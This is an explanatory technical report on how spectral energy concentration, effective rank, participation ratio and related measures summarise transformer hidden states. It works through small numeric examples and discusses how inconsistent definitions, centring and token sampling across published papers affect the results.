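# Spectral energy concentration and effective rank as measures of structure in transformer hidden states

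## Hidden states, activation matrices and singular values

Spectral energy concentration and effective rank are numbers that summarise the internal activity of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. A transformer turns each piece of the input text into a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. These lists form the rows of a matrix. The two measures describe whether the matrix's variation lies mostly along a few directions or spreads over many. Engineers have used such measures to decide which layers of a model should get more memory, and researchers have used them to compare trained models without labelled test data. Both uses assume that the spread of variation reflects how much useful structure the network has found in its input.

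### From tokens to an activation matrix

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A learned embedding matrix maps each token to a vector of d numbers. The transformer then passes these vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it.

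A layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. If x is the hidden state that enters the layer, the computation, in the simplified form that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give without the normalisation steps, is

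m = x + attention(x)

new x = m + feedforward(m)

so a hidden state is the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added up to that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which layers communicate. For anyone who measures hidden states the additive design has an awkward side. The vectors after layer 20 still contain what the earlier 19 layers wrote, unless a later layer has cancelled it, so a measurement at layer 20 describes the accumulated stream and not the work of layer 20 alone.

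Attention lets tokens exchange information. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired, and the model has to draw on the earlier token "chicken" to represent "it" well. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back to d dimensions so that it can be added to the residual stream. Each layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel. In the original transformer, d was 512, and each of the eight heads used queries, keys and values of only 64 numbers.

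Some spectral measurements use the three projections instead of the hidden states. *Exploring Layer-wise Information Effectiveness for Post-Training Quantization in Small Language Models* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses queries, keys and values, while *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the hidden states just before the model's final output step. A projection can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the two choices may give different results for the same model.

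An activation matrix holds the vectors of N tokens as its rows, so it has N rows and as many columns as each vector has entries. A passage of 100 tokens gives a 100 × 512 matrix at each layer of the original transformer, or a 100 × 64 matrix for the queries of a single head. The rows can also come from different passages. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) builds one matrix from the tokens within a prompt and another from many prompts, in which each row is the average of one prompt's token vectors.

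### Singular values and energy

Each row of an activation matrix is a point with d coordinates, so the matrix is a cloud of N points in d-dimensional space. Singular value decomposition finds the axes of that cloud. The first axis is the direction through the origin that maximizes the sum of the points' squared coordinates along it, and the square root of that sum is the largest singular value. Repeating the search among directions at right angles to all those already found gives the next singular value, and so on until no directions are left. The decomposition is written Z = UΣVᵀ, where Z is the activation matrix, the columns of V are the directions, Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal, and U gives each token's relative position along each direction.

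A cloud of four points in two dimensions is enough to see it. Suppose that four tokens have the hidden states (3.4, 3.8), (4.6, 2.2), (−3.4, −3.8) and (−4.6, −2.2). On paper these are the corners of a tilted rectangle, ten units long and two wide, with its centre at the origin. The long axis points in the direction (0.8, 0.6). Every corner lies 5 units from the centre along that axis, the squares add up to 4 × 25 = 100, and the largest singular value is 10. Along the short axis every corner lies 1 unit from the centre, the squares add up to 4, and the other singular value is 2. (With four points the singular values happen to equal the sides of the rectangle. With every point doubled they would be about 14.1 and 2.8.)

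The square of a singular value is its energy. The energies here are 100 and 4, and their total, 104, equals the sum of the squares of all eight numbers in the matrix. The decomposition changes only how that total is distributed. In the original matrix the energy is fairly balanced between the columns, with about 65 in the first and 39 in the second. Measured along the axes of the cloud, 96 per cent of it lies in one direction. The columns look more balanced because the coordinate axes are not aligned with that direction.

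Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating all the hidden states, and every weight matrix that interacts with them to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An individual coordinate of a hidden state therefore has no guaranteed meaning. Singular values do not change under rotation, so a summary built from them at least does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

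Energy is closely related to variance, though the two are the same thing only under a condition. Variance measures spread around the mean, whereas singular values measure reach from the origin. To make them agree one has to centre the data, which means subtracting from every row the average of all the rows. For a centred matrix, as Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, write it,

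σᵢ² = (N − 1) λᵢ

where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, that is, the variance of the cloud along its i-th axis. The rectangle is already centred, so its variances are 100/3 and 4/3, and each direction's share of the variance equals its share of the energy. The relation also holds a trap for readers who compare papers. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so up to a constant they are the energies of the centred activation matrix. Two authors who both write "singular values" may be a square apart.

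Without centring, the singular values and directions can be very different. Adding (−6, 8) to each point moves the whole rectangle ten units along its short axis. Its shape and variances stay the same, but the energy along the short axis is now 404, against 100 along the long one, so the leading singular direction is now the one in which the tokens hardly differ. Most of that 404 comes from the position of the points. Any set of hidden states with a large common component will show the same effect, and a concentrated spectrum may then reflect little more than that component. Wei and colleagues subtract the mean first. Xiao and colleagues equate squared singular values with covariance eigenvalues, but their definition does not subtract the mean, so the equality holds for their measure only if the projected vectors average to zero.

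The ordered list of a matrix's singular values is its spectrum. A spectrum is concentrated when a few values account for most of the energy, and spread out when many values are of similar size. An N × d matrix has at most min(N, d) non-zero singular values, so the hidden states of a 100-token passage span at most 100 of 512 dimensions, or 99 after centring.

### Two readings of the same spectrum

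There are two kinds of candidate for a single number, computed from the spectrum, that measures how much structured information a layer carries. One is the share of the total energy held by the few largest singular values. The other is an effective rank, which converts the spectrum into an equivalent number of directions. Del Giudice (2020), who applies such measures to personality psychology, summarises the structure of K correlated variables by the equivalent number n of independent dimensions with equal variance. This number varies continuously from 1 to K and falls as the correlations grow stronger. The tilted rectangle has an ordinary rank of two because it extends in two directions, but its effective rank lies between one and two.

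Effective rank came from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for algorithms that adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank is a whole number, so it gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, and the usual substitute, driving a particular singular value towards zero, is very sensitive to noise. Effective rank is real-valued and avoids both problems. They tested it on locating diffusive sources from a limited number of measurements, where theory predicts that, with N sources, the right parameter value gives a certain matrix rank N. A low effective rank was good there because the physics required it. For a layer of a language model, nobody knows the correct rank beforehand, and researchers have interpreted the same value in opposite ways.

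Some researchers interpret a concentrated spectrum as a sign of structure. Wei and colleagues describe training as a kind of noise reduction. In their account, a network with random weights produces rather chaotic representations, which become more orderly as the network learns and discards redundant information. Effective rank should then fall during training, and they use the size of the fall as a score for the model. Xiao and colleagues apply the idea to individual layers. Their method, LieQ, is for quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and it has to identify the layers that would suffer most from the loss of precision. They compare the energy share of the leading directions under trained weights with the share under random ones, and interpret an increase as a gain in "structured, task-relevant information". In their most extreme configuration, they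 use a score that combines two spectral measures with one of prediction quality to select a single layer to keep at 4 bits, and reduce all the others to 2.

On the opposite reading, concentration is a failure. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) study image models that learn without labels. A well-known fault of such models is dimensional collapse, in which the outputs for different images lie almost entirely in a few directions. Garrido and colleagues use effective rank to choose among training runs, preferring higher values. They claim that a high rank is necessary for good performance on later tasks, but not that it is sufficient. When introducing spectral measures, Arputharaj and colleagues likewise remark that an ideal representation should avoid concentrating variance in a small number of directions.

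Skean and colleagues accept both descriptions. They treat a few dominant eigenvalues as compression and an even spectrum as a sign of more diverse features, and they look for layers that balance the two. Some of the disagreement may also come from what the rows of the matrix represent. Garrido and colleagues study how far apart a network places different images, while Wei and colleagues study how the tokens of one sentence are arranged. A network could in principle pack the tokens of each sentence into a few directions and still keep the sentences well apart. But that would reconcile the two readings only if each were limited to its own kind of matrix, and it would still leave open whether the dominant directions contain anything useful.

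### Yardsticks from outside the spectrum

The decomposition uses only the activation matrix, not a task, labels or the model's predictions. Researchers therefore have to compare a spectral number with some other measurement to find out whether it tracks useful information.

The most common of these for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On the WikiText2 corpus, Xiao and colleagues report a perplexity of 20.9 for the smallest Qwen3 model they test, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 9.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

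To test what information a layer contains, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the layer's hidden states alone. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

Ablation tests more directly what the network uses. Researchers remove or overwrite part of the network and record how its output changes. Removing an entire layer is easy because the residual stream can bypass it, continuing without the layer's additions. Xiao and colleagues skip each layer in turn and record how far perplexity rises above that of the intact model. They call this quantity "perplexity drop", although a positive value means a rise, so "layer-removal loss" is a plainer name. It measures how much the rest of the trained network depends on the layer, not how much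 information the layer's hidden states contain.

Spearman correlation is the usual statistic for comparing such a measurement with a spectral one across layers. It ranks the values in each list and measures how well the two orderings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. A coefficient near +1 between energy concentration and layer-removal loss would mean that the layers with the most concentrated spectra also do the most damage when removed, whatever the size of the differences between layers.

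## How the spectrum is reduced to one number

The ordinary rank of a matrix is almost useless for measuring concentration, because it counts every non-zero singular value equally, however small. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) computed it for the connection matrices of 679 real networks, from brain wiring diagrams to social networks, and found that it was often comparable to the size of the matrix. They had expected this for matrices of real numbers, because exact linear dependence is infinitely rare among them. Hidden states are also made up of real numbers, so a useful summary has to discount weak directions. There are many ways to do this, and Thibeault and colleagues list seven "effective ranks" in a single table.

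All the summaries below start from the ordered singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, where r is the ordinary rank. Take a small matrix with singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1. Its energies are 100, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 111. Write pᵢ for the share of the energy in direction i:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

The shares in the example are 0.901, 0.081, 0.009 and 0.009. The summaries depend only on the ratios between singular values, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change them. They also do not depend on the directions, so two layers can have identical scores even if their dominant directions have nothing in common.

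### Energy counted from the top

The top-k energy fraction is the sum of the k largest shares:

E_k = p₁ + … + p_k

E_k equals 1 when k directions hold all the energy, and it is lowest, at k/r, when all r directions hold equal energy. In the example, E₁ is 0.90, E₂ is 0.98 and E₃ is 0.99.

One can also fix the fraction of energy and count the directions needed to reach it. The quantity k95 is the smallest k for which E_k reaches 0.95. It ranges from 1, when one direction holds at least 95 per cent of the energy, to 0.95r rounded up, when the spectrum is flat. In the example, k95 is 2, but thresholds of 90 and 99 per cent, also in common use, would give 1 and 3. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, describes rules of this kind, such as keeping enough components for 80 or 90 per cent of the variance, as simple and often arbitrary.

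The choice of k matters just as much. A matrix with only two directions, holding 0.7 and 0.3 of the energy, is less concentrated than the example at k = 1 (0.70 against 0.90) but more concentrated at k = 2 (1.00 against 0.98). Both rankings are correct, since the example has the stronger leading direction and the other matrix has no energy beyond its second direction.

The score for a fixed k also depends on the size of the matrix. With k = 10, a perfectly flat spectrum scores 0.16 if it has 64 directions and 0.30 if it has 33, the maximum for a 33-token passage. The 2025 preprint on LieQ, the quantization method that uses top-k energy to compare layers, gives the formula without a value for k, so readers cannot tell whether the order of its layers depends on that choice.

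Averaging over every k avoids having to choose one. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) does this with a score called eigenvalue early enrichment. The score is the average gap between the curve of E_k against k and the straight line that a flat spectrum would give, scaled so that it is 0 for a flat spectrum and close to 1 when one direction among many holds all the energy. However, the score depends on how many directions the analyst includes, even empty ones.

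### Effective rank from entropy

The two measures that this report calls effective ranks use the whole spectrum and need no cut-off. Roy and Vetterli's original version works with the singular values themselves, before squaring. Each is divided by their sum,

qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

and the singular-value effective rank is

exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is 0 when one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and log r when all r shares are equal. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into an effective number of directions, from 1 to r, much as perplexity does for tokens. An effective rank of 20 is what 20 equally strong directions would give. In the example, the shares are 10/15, 3/15, 1/15 and 1/15, the entropy is 0.953, and the singular-value effective rank is about 2.59. Garrido and colleagues use the singular-value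 effective rank, under the name RankMe, to choose among image models.

Roy and Vetterli illustrate effective rank with a 4 × 4 correlation matrix in which neighbouring variables have correlation ρ and opposite ones have correlation ρ². The ordinary rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The effective rank is 4 when ρ is 0, and by their formula it falls to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

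The energy effective rank has the same form, with the energy shares pᵢ in place of the qᵢ:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This measure also runs from 1 to r, with the same extreme cases. In the example it is about 1.47, so squaring the four numbers first lowers the result from about two and a half directions to about one and a half.

Roy and Vetterli remark that the basic properties of their measure still hold, with minor modifications, if one normalises by norms other than the plain sum. They also use a result that Campbell published in 1960 to give the number an operational meaning, which bears on the choice between the two versions. Given R independent random vectors with M entries each, the products of one entry from each vector form an array that needs M^R coefficients to describe exactly. As R grows, a much smaller number K of coefficients is enough to make the relative error vanish, and the R-th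 root of K approaches the exponential of the entropy. On average, each vector therefore needs about that many coefficients instead of M.

Campbell's result uses the entropy of the vectors' variances along their principal axes. Roy and Vetterli apply it to their definition by choosing vectors whose variances equal the singular values σᵢ. For a centred activation matrix, though, the variances of the hidden states are proportional to σᵢ², so Campbell's count applies directly to the energy effective rank. The singular-value version is the corresponding count for hypothetical data in which every standard deviation has been replaced by its square root, which spreads the variance more evenly across the axes than in the real data. This weakens the claim that RankMe counts the dimensions of the data, though it does not make RankMe a worse predictor.

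### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio is

(Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

and the stable rank is

Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁

The participation ratio and the stable rank both equal 1 when a single direction holds all the energy, and r when the spectrum is flat. In the example, the participation ratio is 111² / 10,083, or about 1.22, and the stable rank is 111/100, or 1.11. The stable rank is the reciprocal of the top-1 energy fraction, so reporting one alongside the other adds no information.

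There is a simple way to see how these numbers relate. Pick a unit of energy at random and note the share held by the direction it belongs to. In the example the result is 0.901 nine times out of ten, and occasionally 0.081 or 0.009. Each measure is the reciprocal of some typical value of that share:

- the stable rank uses the largest value, 0.90;
- the participation ratio uses the arithmetic mean, 0.82;
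- the energy effective rank uses the geometric mean, 0.68;
- the ordinary rank uses the harmonic mean, 0.25.

An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same values, so its reciprocal is never larger. This is why the participation ratio cannot exceed the energy effective rank. In symbols, the logarithm is a concave function, so the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

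Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ≤ log Σ pᵢ²

Reversing the signs and taking exponentials gives the inequality between the two measures. They are equal only when all the non-zero shares are equal.

The singular-value effective rank also has a place in the order. Squaring widens the ratio between any larger singular value and any smaller one, which shifts weight towards the top of the list and lowers the entropy. The energy effective rank can therefore never exceed the singular-value version, and for every matrix

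1 ≤ stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ energy effective rank ≤ singular-value effective rank ≤ r

Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, place all of these in one family, borrowed from ecology, where Hill's numbers convert the relative abundances of species into an equivalent number of equally common ones. For shares pᵢ and an order s the effective number is

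(Σ pᵢˢ)^(1/(1−s))

When applied to the energy shares, the family gives the participation ratio at order s = 2, the energy effective rank as s approaches 1, and the stable rank as s grows without limit. When applied to the unsquared shares qᵢ, it gives Roy and Vetterli's version of effective rank as s approaches 1. A lower order gives weak directions more weight. The analyst chooses both the order and whether to square the singular values, and each choice affects how much the tail of the spectrum counts.

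Thépaut and Verzelen give a statistical reason to prefer some members of the family. They study how accurately one can summarise a matrix's singular values when each observed entry includes independent random noise. Sums of even powers are much easier to recover than other sums. The participation ratio needs only second and fourth powers. RankMe divides by the plain sum of the singular values, for which the unavoidable error is larger by a factor of roughly the number of singular values, up to a logarithm. Noise adds a little to every weak direction, and the plain sum includes all of those additions. The result is a reason for caution about any summary that depends heavily on the small singular values, although hidden states are not noisy measurements in this sense.

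### What squaring does to a dominant direction

In the example, the largest singular value accounts for 67 per cent of the sum of singular values but 90 per cent of the energy. If it doubles from 10 to 20 while the others stay the same, the singular-value effective rank falls from 2.59 to 1.99 and the energy effective rank falls from 1.47 to 1.15. Neither measure can go below 1, so it is fairer to compare how far each is above 1. That distance shrinks by 38 per cent for the singular-value effective rank and by 68 per cent for the energy effective rank.

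As one singular value σ₁ grows much larger than the rest, the share left for the others falls in proportion to 1/σ₁ without squaring and to 1/σ₁² with squaring. A squared measure therefore approaches 1 much sooner, and near 1 it barely changes when the other singular values do. This matters for transformers because a few extreme tokens can create a dominant direction of this kind.

The participation ratio cannot exceed 1/p₁², where p₁ is the leading direction's share of the energy. The energy effective rank has no such limit. If the leading direction holds 70 per cent of the energy, the participation ratio stays below 2.05, even when the remaining 30 per cent is spread evenly over a thousand directions.

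### Equal tops, different tails

Two spectra with the same top-1 energy of 0.7 show the difference. One has the remaining 0.3 in a single direction, while the other has it spread over thirty directions with 0.01 in each. The table also includes the running example and a spectrum of 1,000 directions whose energies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

| Measure | Singular values 10, 3, 1, 1 | 0.7 and one direction of 0.3 | 0.7 and thirty directions of 0.01 | Energies 1, 1/2, …, 1/1000 |
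|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 energy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| k95 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 688 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 7.5 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 34 |
| Energy effective rank | 1.47 | 1.84 | 5.11 | 180 |
| Singular-value effective rank | 2.59 | 1.96 | 24.1 | 787 |

Top-1 energy and stable rank are the same for the two middle columns, and the participation ratio barely differs. The energy effective rank nearly triples, from 1.84 to 5.11. The singular-value version rises twelvefold, to 24, because thirty directions with singular values of 0.1 add up to more than the leading direction's 0.84. This sensitivity helps if the thirty directions hold rare but useful distinctions that a coarser measure would overlook, but if they are clutter, the singular-value effective rank mostly reflects it.

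The first two columns of numbers can rank the same spectra in opposite orders. The running example is more spread out than the two-direction spectrum by singular-value effective rank (2.59 against 1.96) but less spread out by energy effective rank (1.47 against 1.84). If these were two layers of one model, squaring the singular values would swap their places in a ranking and could change any rank correlation computed from it.

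The last column shows how much the measures can differ for a single smooth spectrum. A 1,000-dimensional layer would appear to use seven or eight directions by stable rank but 787 by RankMe, so an effective rank is nearly meaningless without its formula.

An effective rank also does not describe the shape of the data, even when the formula is clear. The spectrum with thirty weak directions has an energy effective rank of 5.11, but it has one dominant direction and no distinct group of five. Del Giudice makes the same point with ellipsoids in three dimensions. An ellipsoid squeezed along two of its axes has an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 by the entropy formula, although it looks nothing like a flat disc. One that looks more like a disc scores 2.5. He also notes that the number reflects both signal and noise, so adding noise to a set of variables weakens their correlations and raises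 their effective dimensionality.

### The power-law exponent

The remaining summary describes how quickly the spectrum falls instead of counting directions. In many networks the variances λᵢ along successive axes roughly follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

On a log-log plot, this power law is a straight line with slope −α, so fitting a line gives the exponent. α is 0 for a flat spectrum and has no upper limit. A larger α means a steeper fall and more concentrated energy. The last column of the table has α = 1 exactly. Because the energies are the squares of the singular values, the singular values follow a power law with exponent α/2.

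Unlike the other measures, α has a proposed ideal value. According to Arputharaj and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) argued that representations are particularly good when α is near 1, where the spectrum is neither too flat nor too steep. A theoretical result for linear networks supports this. With infinitely many dimensions and a power-law spectrum, these networks generalise nearly optimally only when α = 1. If this also holds for transformers, a more concentrated spectrum is not always better, and neither is a more spread-out one.

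Alpha depends on which part of the spectrum one fits, because few spectra are straight lines from end to end. A line through all four points of the running example gives α of about 3.6, and a line through the last two gives 0. Four points are too few for a serious fit, but the problem remains with more. Arputharaj and colleagues fit from the tenth eigenvalue up to 90 per cent of the dimension for every model. Applied to the spectrum with thirty weak directions, that rule gives α = 0, the value for a perfectly even spectrum, because it leaves out the first nine eigenvalues, including the one that holds 70 per cent of the energy.

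Arputharaj and colleagues also used the power law to test RankMe and the stable rank. They computed both measures for artificial spectra with α between −2 and 2 and between 100 and 5,000 dimensions. (After sorting, a negative α gives a spectrum that is nearly flat and then drops sharply at the end, a shape they also found in real image models.) Both measures peaked at α = 0, as follows from their formulas. Near that peak, the stable rank changed steeply while RankMe hardly changed, so the stable rank is better at distinguishing between nearly even spectra.

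Width also affected both measures. When α was positive, they grew more slowly than the number of dimensions, so a wider model scored lower than a narrower one with the same α even after each score was divided by the model's dimension. When α was zero or negative, dividing by the dimension was enough to make models comparable. No single correction for width therefore makes small and large models comparable across all spectra.

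### One name for several formulas

Del Giudice complains of the "confusing terminology" in this literature, and work on transformers has added to it. The most misleading term is "compactness", which ordinarily suggests concentration but here describes a measure that is high when the spectrum is spread out. In their August 2025 preprint on LieQ, Xiao and colleagues define representational compactness as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum, which is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. They note that uniform singular values give a high score, which they interpret as redundancy, and that a few dominant values give a low one.

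The version that Xiao and colleagues published in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics keeps the name and the interpretation but squares the singular values before normalising them, which makes "compactness" the energy effective rank. For the running example, this would lower the score from 2.59 to 1.47. The later paper also uses "compactness" in both senses. Its introduction recommends higher precision for the layer with the "most compactness", but its selection rule picks the layer whose compactness score has fallen furthest below that of an untrained counterpart.

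The measure's role changed along with its definition. The 2025 version combined compactness, top-k energy and layer-removal loss into one score, weighted equally by default. In the 2026 version, compactness alone selects the layers, and top-k energy is only a supporting check. Yet both versions report identical perplexities for LieQ on the Qwen3 and LLaMA3 models at 2 and 3 bits. Perhaps both rules picked the same layers every time, or perhaps the 2026 version corrected the written formula to match code that had squared the values all along. It is unclear from the papers which explanation is right, so anyone reproducing the method has to try both versions.

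The term "effective rank" also has more than one meaning. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites Roy and Vetterli for the term but uses it for the number of singular values that exceed some fraction of the largest. The running example would have an effective rank of 2 if that fraction were one fifth, and 4 if it were one twentieth. The paper separately defines "transformation entropy" as the entropy of the normalised singular values, and the exponential of this entropy is what Roy and Vetterli called effective rank. *CAST* applies these metrics to the estimated matrix that best maps one layer's hidden states to the next layer's. A low value therefore means that the layer compresses its input, but not necessarily that the hidden states themselves are concentrated. The paper also uses "alpha" for the rate of an exponential decay instead of the exponent of a power law.

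Thibeault and colleagues use "effective rank" for all seven measures. One is a version of k95 with the threshold at 90 per cent, which they label "energy". Another is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, which is 1.5 in the running example and lies between the stable rank and Roy and Vetterli's measure. Arputharaj and colleagues show that "NE Sum", introduced as a measure of how evenly variance is spread, equals the stable rank whenever the data are centred.

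Neuroscientists usually use the participation ratio, but the name can refer to values on different scales. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) reports a participation ratio of 0.18 for the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, against 0.5 for a random matrix of the same size. A participation ratio cannot be below 1, so these figures must be fractions of the number of neurons, about 18,000. Even a matrix of independent random entries, which has no structure, reaches only half the maximum. The paper uses "effective rank" only for a related quantity in its model of such networks, and by its conversion formula, a participation ratio of 0.18 corresponds to an effective rank of about 0.28.

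## Which tokens go into the matrix, and what extreme tokens do to it

The same formula can give an effective rank near 1 or near 300 for one layer of one model, depending on how the researcher prepares the activation matrix. The researcher has to choose which tokens supply the rows, whether to keep them separate or average them, whether to subtract the mean, whether to scale every row to the same norm, and where in the layer to read the hidden states. The largest differences come from a few tokens, usually the first of a passage, whose hidden states can have norms hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

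### One passage, many passages, or one token from each

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, build one matrix per prompt, with every token as a row, and average the resulting entropies over thousands of prompts. Their number describes how the tokens of a passage differ from one another. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, puts the tokens of 256 passages into a single matrix of about 31,000 rows, so differences between passages count as well. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, take only the last token of each of 15,000 sequences. (They call their measure RankMe, but they compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which makes it the energy effective rank.)

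Li and colleagues use the last token because, in a model where tokens attend only to earlier ones, it is the only token that can draw on the whole passage. Its hidden state after the last layer also determines the model's prediction of the next token. However, the resulting matrix holds no information about how the tokens within a passage relate to one another, and it leaves out the first token.

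Skean and colleagues build one of their two matrices by averaging all the tokens of a passage into one row. This keeps what the tokens share and suppresses what varies among them. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a vector common to all tokens and an independent deviation, with equal energy on average. In a matrix with one row per token, the common vector holds half the energy. Averaging 64 tokens per passage cuts the energy of the deviations to 1/64, so the common vector's share rises above 98 per cent although the network is the same.

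Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained a stack of six feedforward blocks, with no attention, to fill in masked tokens in artificial 64-token sequences. A Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it, generated the sequences from a vocabulary of 16. In one setting, the chain stayed among the same few tokens for around 30 steps. When each of 64 sequences was averaged into a single row, the singular-value effective rank fell 6.5-fold from the input to the last block. When each of the 4,096 tokens had its own row, the effective rank did not fall. They attribute the whole fall to averaging, because sequences that stay on the same tokens have similar averages, so the 64 rows form a few clusters regardless of what the network does.

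There are two reasons for caution about this example. First, clustered sequences would explain a low rank among the averages, but the sequences are just as clustered at the input as at the last block, so clustering alone does not explain a fall with depth. Second, Haggi-Mani and Rish's next paper, *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026), reports a different result. They trained the same kind of network on the same kind of slow chain and again kept every token as a separate row, expressly to avoid the artefact. The effective rank fell from 12.7 to 1.8, about sevenfold, even though the paper's introduction repeats the earlier finding that it is preserved. Arithmetic shows that averaging can concentrate a spectrum, but how much it did so in this network is uncertain.

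The same network has no attention or positional information, so every occurrence of a token has the same hidden state. The 4,096 rows therefore contain at most 16 distinct vectors, and the rank cannot exceed 16. When Haggi-Mani and Rish added attention, hidden states depended on the surrounding tokens, and the effective rank on the slow chain rose to about 25.

### The ceiling set by the number of tokens

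The rank of an activation matrix cannot exceed the smaller of N and d, and the participation ratio meets a slightly lower ceiling. If every entry is independent noise with variance 1, the energies add up to about Nd and their squares to about Nd(N + d), so the participation ratio is about

(Nd)² / (Nd(N + d)) = Nd / (N + d)

For 128 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, this gives a participation ratio of 124. The noise extends equally in all 4,096 directions, but a sample of 128 tokens can capture only a small part of that. Both effective ranks must lie between the participation ratio and the rank, so they are also between about 124 and 128. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, the participation ratio of the noise would be 114. The fourfold difference in width has little effect because the number of tokens nearly determines the result.

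Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give a more general law. If γ is the participation ratio that an unlimited sample would show, then a sample of P inputs and Q neurons gives, on average,

1 / (observed value) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The reciprocals of P, Q and γ add, so the smallest of the three has the most influence. Neuroscientists need the Q term because they record only some of a brain's neurons. We can read all of a language model's coordinates, which leaves roughly 1/N + 1/γ for N tokens. With 100 tokens, a layer with a true value of 50 would score about 33 and a layer with a true value of 500 would score about 83, so a tenfold difference would look like a 2.5-fold one.

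The bias arises because the usual formula multiplies each row by itself as well as by the others, and in a small sample these self-products are a large share of the total. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over products of distinct rows. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions, their estimates were close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested the method on a Llama3 base model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 rows, the ordinary estimate was much too low, but its curve across layers had the right overall shape. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers that were not visible in the ordinary one.

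This is fairly reassuring for comparing layers on one fixed sample, but less so for comparing values between papers. The simple law also assumes that the rows have similar lengths, but hidden states in the middle layers of a language model often don't. Neighbouring tokens in a passage are also not independent, so 128 consecutive tokens may be equivalent to fewer than 128 independent rows.

Noise can instead raise the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers matrices in which each row is the mean of one token's hidden states over several contexts. A mean over few contexts retains some random error, which is spread about equally over all d dimensions and adds a small constant to every variance. For example, if ten directions in a 1,000-dimensional space have variance 1 and the rest have zero, the participation ratio is 10. An error variance of only 0.01 per direction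 raises it to about 39, because the other 990 directions now contribute. To correct for this, *Through the Looking Glass* splits the contexts into two disjoint halves and uses the covariance between them, since errors that are independent in the two halves cancel on average.

Sequence length directly affects a single-passage matrix because it sets N. The effect is weaker when the matrix takes one token from each sequence. Li and colleagues varied both the number and the length of the sequences for OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, and found the same pattern of rises and falls over training each time. Sequence length also affects attention statistics. Haggi-Mani and Rish note in their second paper that the entropy of a token's attention weights can range up to the logarithm of the sequence length, so it tends to grow with length even in a model that has learned to attend to a fixed number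 of positions.

### Centring, rescaling and the point of measurement

Centring removes a component that all tokens share, but it does little about one that only a few tokens have. If one row in N is extreme, the mean contains only 1/N of it, and subtracting the mean removes only 1/N of the row's energy, which is less than 1 per cent for 128 tokens. Centring therefore does not protect against an extreme first token. Wang remarks that implementations rarely report whether they centre. Even when they do, the term may refer to different operations. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each column's mean over inputs from subtracting each row's mean over neurons, and the two generally give different dimensionalities.

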